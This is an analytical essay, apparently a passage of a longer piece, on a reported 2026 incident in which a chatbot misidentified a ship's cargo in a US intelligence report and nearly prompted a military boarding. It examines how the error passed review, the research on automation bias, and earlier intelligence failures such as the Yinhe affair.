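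CNN's four anonymous sources all said that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

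Only one source said the report "almost started a war", but later accounts have made this sound like a shared view. For example, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) attributes the phrase to CNN's sources in general. The difference matters because a participant could have observed the aircraft and the boarding party, whereas the claim about a war is a prediction of what China would have done.

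Accounts also differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. This looks like a misreading of CNN's account, in which the analyst wrote the report and other officials investigated it.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. No one has published the analyst's questions, the chatbot's answers or the finished report. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and CENTCOM did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The outline is plausible and fairly detailed, but it depends on one news organisation's sources.

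### How the error passed each stage

The false identification went through several hands before anyone caught it:

| Stage | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cargo | The chatbot combined public and secret information and got the cargo wrong | Reading the manifest again, or asking a specialist in nuclear equipment |
| Writing the report | AI put the finding into the standard format | A note that a chatbot had made the identification |
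| Circulation | The report reached other parts of the military | A reader who asked for the original intelligence |
| Preparing the operation | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | A second source that did not depend on the chatbot |
| Final check | Officials examined the intelligence behind the report | This check did expose it |

It is unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have hallucinated an item that was not on the manifest, or it may have misidentified a real item as being for nuclear weapons. Many industrial goods, such as pumps and valves, have both civilian and nuclear uses. Anyone who compared the answer with the manifest would probably have caught an invented item, but it might have taken an engineer to see that a real pump was harmless.

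Combining public records and intercepted messages could have made the report's conclusion look stronger than it was. Analysts usually gain confidence when the two kinds of source agree. But if a chatbot combines them into one conclusion, a reader cannot tell whether each supported it separately or whether the program used a guess to connect them. During the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the computer's display with separate sensor data. The people who received the report about the ship had only its conclusion, as far as anyone has said.

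The report's standard format then hid where its conclusion came from. An officer who has read hundreds of reports with the same headings and tone will reasonably assume that an analyst did the usual work on this one too. Before chatbots, poor analysis often came with signs of haste, such as gaps and awkward phrasing, but AI removes these signs without improving the analysis.

Additional reviewers are a safeguard only if they check the report against the original intelligence. Suppose that three offices review a report, and that each would catch 80 per cent of serious errors by checking in this way. If they work independently, fewer than one error in 100 will get past all three. If the second and third offices rely on the first office's check, one error in five will get through, even though all three have approved the report.

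Distance may also have made the report harder to check. Special Operations Command Pacific issued it, according to a letter from three senators quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), but the ship was in the Middle East. If forces in one region were acting on the work of an analyst in another, they were less likely to know the analyst or to ask informally how the cargo had been identified.

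### Hours, not seconds

Nobody has published a timeline, but people clearly made the decisions at human speed. They had to read the report, plan an interception, assemble a boarding party and launch aircraft. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots takes a day to cover 360 nautical miles, so the officers probably had hours to check the cargo. Their time was limited, because the ship might have reached a port where they could not board it, but they had far longer than the minute a Patriot crew had to decide whether a British jet was a missile.

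AI may still have contributed by producing work faster than people could check it, as in the invented headquarters. A chatbot can read a manifest and draft a page in a minute or two, but finding the original intercepts and calling a nuclear specialist still takes as long as before.

The Pentagon is encouraging this kind of use. Its AI acceleration strategy aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, at all levels of classification, according to a memo quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, which should mean that someone can follow a conclusion back to its source. But Schuler, citing CNN's reporting, writes that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

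Oversight has not grown as quickly. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Even fully staffed, the office could not have checked individual intelligence reports, but it could have written a rule requiring analysts to disclose when a chatbot has identified something, and seen whether they followed it.

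### Experiments on automation bias

Keating calls the ship episode a textbook example of automation bias. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

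Those students had correct information and still deferred to the computer. The analyst was in a similar position if the manifest was at hand. However, accepting a machine's answer can be reasonable. If an analyst working alone identifies 80 per cent of cargoes correctly and a chatbot identifies 95 per cent, always accepting the chatbot's answer cuts the analyst's errors by three-quarters. After weeks of good answers, checking will feel like a waste of time, and the analyst will have no way of telling which answers are wrong. Undetected errors may be acceptable in a routine summary of shipping traffic, but not in a reason to board a Chinese vessel.

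In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use such advice in a military setting. The 9,000 participants were adults from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After they gave a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how they described the adviser's competence and testing, and measured how much each participant knew about AI and had used it.

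People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its suggestions. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

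This pattern is a concern for a military that is giving chatbots to millions of people at once, because many of them will move from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little. It also suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it taught people to use a chatbot without showing them how it fails. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and did not test training. People who have learned a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways such as being more willing to question an answer.

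The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, not officers with careers and lives at stake. Professional analysts might check more carefully because they understand the consequences, or less carefully because they have more to read.

Automation bias also explains only part of what went wrong. It fits the analyst, who apparently accepted a chatbot's answer without enough checking, better than the officers who planned the operation. They seem not to have realised at first that a chatbot was involved, and trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Horowitz and Kahn's participants knew whether their advice came from a person or a machine, and could adjust their trust accordingly. Teaching commanders about the weaknesses of AI will not help them if they are not told which reports it helped to write.

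### False intelligence before AI

Intelligence services made this kind of mistake long before they used chatbots. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued. Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, searched it in the port of Dammam and found no such chemicals. In 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were probably for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought that the tubes were for rockets. The false claim became part of the American case for invading Iraq.

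These cases are a serious objection to treating the 2026 episode as a new danger. The *Yinhe* affair involved the same two countries, the same region and a false claim about weapons materials, and the aluminium tubes case shows that human experts can also mistake ordinary equipment for nuclear components. A sceptic could add that the 2026 error lasted a much shorter time and did less damage than either earlier error.

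Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts much of this. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, who did not explain the uncertainty in their data or ask where it came from. But with AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see where the data came from.

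Schneider's view is a professional judgement rather than an experimental result, but the two older cases offer some support for it. People inside the government could see the dispute over the tubes because identifiable experts disagreed in writing, even though leaders overrode them. If a chatbot's reasoning includes two explanations but its report gives only one, officials have no dissenting expert to consult. AI also makes it easier for one person to produce a finished report that would once have needed several people, any of whom might have questioned it.

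A developer could, however, build a chatbot to show its sources. It could quote the line of the manifest it relied on, list other possible uses for the item and mark which claims came from intercepts. That would make a careful analyst's work easier than it was in 1993, but a careless one could still delete the caveats before sending the report. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended an older remedy to Feng, checking information against several sources. With chatbots, those sources must be independent of the program as well as of each other.

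### How close it came to a war

The boarding would have been a deliberate act based on false information, which does not fit neatly into any of the usual kinds of escalation. The commanders presumably knew that China would object, but they would have taken a risk that they might have refused if they had known what was on board.

A boarding alone would not have started a war with China. China would also have had to respond with force instead of a protest, perhaps because the ship's crew resisted or someone was killed. The 1993 *Yinhe* affair ended without violence, but that search took place in port with China's agreement, and China's navy was far weaker than it is now. A raid by armed Americans in the middle of a war would have been much harder for Beijing to ignore.

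The Americans would also have learned of their mistake soon after searching the cargo. That would have given Washington a reason to apologise and release the ship within hours, provided nobody had been hurt. The known facts therefore don't support the source's statement that the report "almost started a war", though it is fair to say it almost started a dangerous crisis.

The published Chinese reaction was mild. In the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, Feng quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University as saying that China and the United States should set up ways to keep technological failures from becoming security crises, and that this would not require them to share algorithms or military models. The article appeared four days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, when the party had a reason to avoid a quarrel. It also quoted analysts, not the government, so it is poor evidence of how China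 would have reacted to a boarding.

Democratic Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both the ship episode and the strike on Minab. In a letter quoted by IANS, they accused the agencies of putting AI adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on the use of AI in national security. The senators cited public reports, so their letter does not independently confirm CNN's account. No findings from such an inquiry appear to have become public by early December.

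The senators also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures in AI-assisted targeting. The answer would help show how reliable the safeguards are, as would knowing how officials found the error in the ship report. If they found it through a check made before every boarding, the safeguards worked, though late. A similar report could get through next time if the error was caught only because one officer happened to be curious.

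### The four questions

People had time to correct the error. The analyst could have reread the manifest before sending the report, and everyone who received it probably had hours to ask for the original intelligence. The case supports the claim that AI can increase the amount of work that needs checking faster than a military increases the amount it checks. It does not directly support the claim that machines act too fast for people to intervene.

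This kind of error was foreseeable, because chatbots were well known for stating false things confidently. Nobody could have predicted that one would misidentify this particular cargo, but a rule requiring a person to verify any claim before forces act on it would not have required that prediction.

People stopped the operation after aircraft had taken off. As with the *Vincennes*, several people relied on information that had passed through one weak point. This time, someone checked the source before the person in command gave the final order.

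The error did not escalate because the Americans caught it before China had anything to respond to. It is not known whether the ship's crew or the Chinese military noticed the aircraft. The episode shows that a false AI-assisted report can bring armed forces close to confronting a nuclear power, but not how that power would have responded.
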